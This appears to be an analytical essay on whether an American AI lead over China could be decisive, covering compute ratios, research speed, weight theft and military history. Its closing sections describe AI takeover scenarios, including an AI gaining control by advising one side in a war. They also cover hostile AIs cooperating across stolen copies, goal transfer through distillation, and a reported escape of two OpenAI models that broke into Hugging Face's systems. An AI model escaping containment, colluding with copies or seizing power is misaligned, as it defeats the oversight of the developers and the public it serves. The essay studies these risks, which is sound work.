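Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could use its research findings. It can keep some of those findings out of print, as it did here, but it cannot stop employees from leaving with them.

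Selling a model helps competitors catch up, because they can use it in their own research. A leader could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose revenue, and a competitor might sell an equally good one. Followers get less from the same model if they have fewer chips to run it on. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their own models with 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

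If followers depend on the leader's models, withholding a new model slows their research and prevents them from distilling that model. But if several American companies have similar models, withholding one makes little difference unless the other companies withhold theirs too.

### How much does more compute help?

Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, argues that America's lasting advantage over China is compute, because its lead in research is only a few months. He puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. Other estimates are somewhat lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of the compute it counted at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put the ratio at roughly seven and the American lead in models at six to nine months.

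Each country's compute is divided among companies, so Parrack also compares individual companies. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' AI is equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

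These figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. The true relationship is uncertain:

research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^x

With a compute ratio of 3.5, the speed ratio is 1.9 if x is about 0.5. It would be 1.5 if x were 0.3 and 2.4 if x were 0.7.

On Parrack's figures, an American company could give up 70% of its research compute and still match its Chinese counterpart's speed. He concludes that the United States has room to slow AI research for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping at 15% the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that this would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. In their illustrative example, a company starts with a share of 64%, so the cap would cut its research compute by 77% and leave it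 slightly slower than a Chinese rival that made no cuts.

Compute also determines how many copies of an AI a country can run. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could use about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over as China. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15.

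Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies continue to compete. If three equally large Chinese companies combined their compute, the leading American company's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold. By Parrack's square-root relationship, its research would then be only 8% faster. American companies could pool their compute too, but they might need the government's help.

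Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed or the United States accidentally fell behind. More chips for China would directly reduce the nine-to-one ratio. If the United States fell behind, the two sides would no longer have equally good AI, as he assumes, and better Chinese models could make up for fewer chips. Theft is much less of a problem for the lead in compute than for the lead in research, which he calls illusory if China can take it overnight.

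### A three-month lead

Suppose an American company finishes an AI on 1 January that can do almost all of its research, and its closest foreign rival, without stealing anything, finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If both then improve at the same rate, the lead stays at three months. If research moves at twice the old pace, that lead equals six months of earlier progress, and at 20 times the old pace it equals five years. Military technology as a whole would have to advance 120 times as fast as it used to for a three-month lead to match Kokotajlo's 30-year lead.

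The rival has to copy more than the AI itself to match everything the leader could do with it:

| What the rival must match | Time to copy it | Faster during the three months |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Weeks to months | Copying at today's pace, compounding at a much higher one |
| Weights | About a day if stolen, about three months if retrained | Copying, if theft succeeds |
| Chips | Years | Neither |
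| Factories | Years, unless the rival already has them | Neither |
| Organisation | Months for a company, years for an armed force | Neither |

At today's pace, ideas spread quickly enough to limit the leader's gains. Moonshot, for example, matched Claude Fable 5.1 within two months. If an automated researcher made the leader 20 times faster, it could produce five years' worth of ideas in three months. The rival's researchers could not absorb these quickly even if some leaked, so the leader's advantage would keep growing until the rival had an automated researcher too.

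Copied ideas may also help a rival less if it has fewer chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The difference in efficiency gains would be much smaller between a leader and a rival with 3.5 times less compute.

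A rival that stole the AI's weights would erase the lead at once and gain an automated researcher to work on the next model. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. The start-up did not steal a model, but a state could put far more effort into an attack.

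The leader could rebuild its lead if it had more compute. If its research were 1.9 times as fast as the thief's, the thief would need 12 months to make the progress the leader makes in 6.3. The leader would regain a three-month lead after a little more than six months if nobody stole its weights again.

Neither side could change its supply of chips much by April. An advanced chip usually takes three months or more to make, so one started on 1 January might not be ready when the lead ended. The leader could only install chips already on the way. The delay is much longer for China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

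Factories grow slowly too. Even if the leader could double its number of robots every six months, it would have only 41% more after three months. China already makes about 30% of the world's manufactured goods, so an American leader would start behind in manufacturing.

Organisation may change fastest inside an AI company. Its instructions for directing thousands of AI agents are files, which a thief could take along with the model weights. An armed force changes more slowly because it has to buy equipment, train people and practise, as navies found with aircraft carriers. The leader is unlikely to reorganise its forces within three months, so its rival would have no new military organisation to copy.

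A three-month lead could therefore be decisive only if research became many times faster and its results could be used without building new factories or reorganising the army.

### Does the advantage have to reach the physical world?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improves very rapidly. He thought AI far beyond human ability might shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small drones. He compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. In the 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

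The Gulf War comparison leaves out the years American factories had spent turning better technology into thousands of tanks, aircraft and guided bombs. Iraq was also not America's strongest rival and had no nuclear weapons.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from striking back. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and drones to find missile submarines, and robot factories to build huge numbers of interceptors. Building all of this hardware would again involve physical delays.

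Hacking is the most plausible exception, because an attacker can use software against other software without building a new factory. But defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and in October 2026 open-weight models were only about six or seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. A cyberattack might disrupt the orders to a submarine at sea, but it would not sink the submarine. Hacking would probably be decisive only if it gave the attacker control of physical weapons or of the people who command them.

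Rivals that saw a decisive advantage coming could also try to stop the leader from getting it. Katzke and Futerman think they might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, even at the risk of war, and give this as a reason for countries not to race. A rival that can credibly threaten such an attack does not need to copy the AI in time, but the threat works only if the rival knows how far the leader has got.

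An AI might also use armies that already exist. Participants in Grace's discussion compared such an AI to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo thought the allies strengthened the comparison. An AI could likewise advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in control when the war was over.

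The Spanish won before the Aztecs or Incas could copy much. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no single ruler for the Spanish to capture, had more time. Lautaro, a Mapuche who had learned about horses while serving the Spanish governor, won a battle in 1553 in which the governor died. The Mapuche later built their own cavalry and kept much of their land independent until the nineteenth century.

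### What would rivals copy from a hostile AI?

If an AI turned against its developer, a rival might steal the AI's weights, hoping to defend itself with an equally strong model. The copy would have the same goals as the original unless the rival changed them, and the rival might not know what those goals were. The two AIs could become enemies if each sought power for itself, but they would have reason to cooperate if they wanted the same outcome for the world, and the theft could then help the AI spread.

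Distillation might also pass on some of the AI's goals. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on lists of numbers written by a teacher model they had set up to favour owls. The student also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This generally did not happen when the two models had different base models, so a Chinese model distilled from Claude should be less likely to pick up goals this way than a copy built on Claude's own weights. The Chinese model could still pick up goals that showed in Claude's answers.

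Models that other developers built independently are safer to use for defence against an AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. The case shows that a defender can get useful help from a different developer's AI, although the Chinese model helped only after the break-in and OpenAI's models were not trying to take over the world.

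A hostile AI would also give rival companies and governments a reason to work together. They could share warnings, block its access to computers and cut off its funding. They might be slow to do so if they disagreed about whether the threat was real, or if the AI offered to help some of them.

America's advantage in compute would be less reliable against a hostile American AI than against China. Parrack expects that the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but this assumes that the defenders stay loyal. A hostile AI from a leading American company might already be running on a large share of that compute. Its opponents would need chips that it did not control and a model good enough to make use of them.
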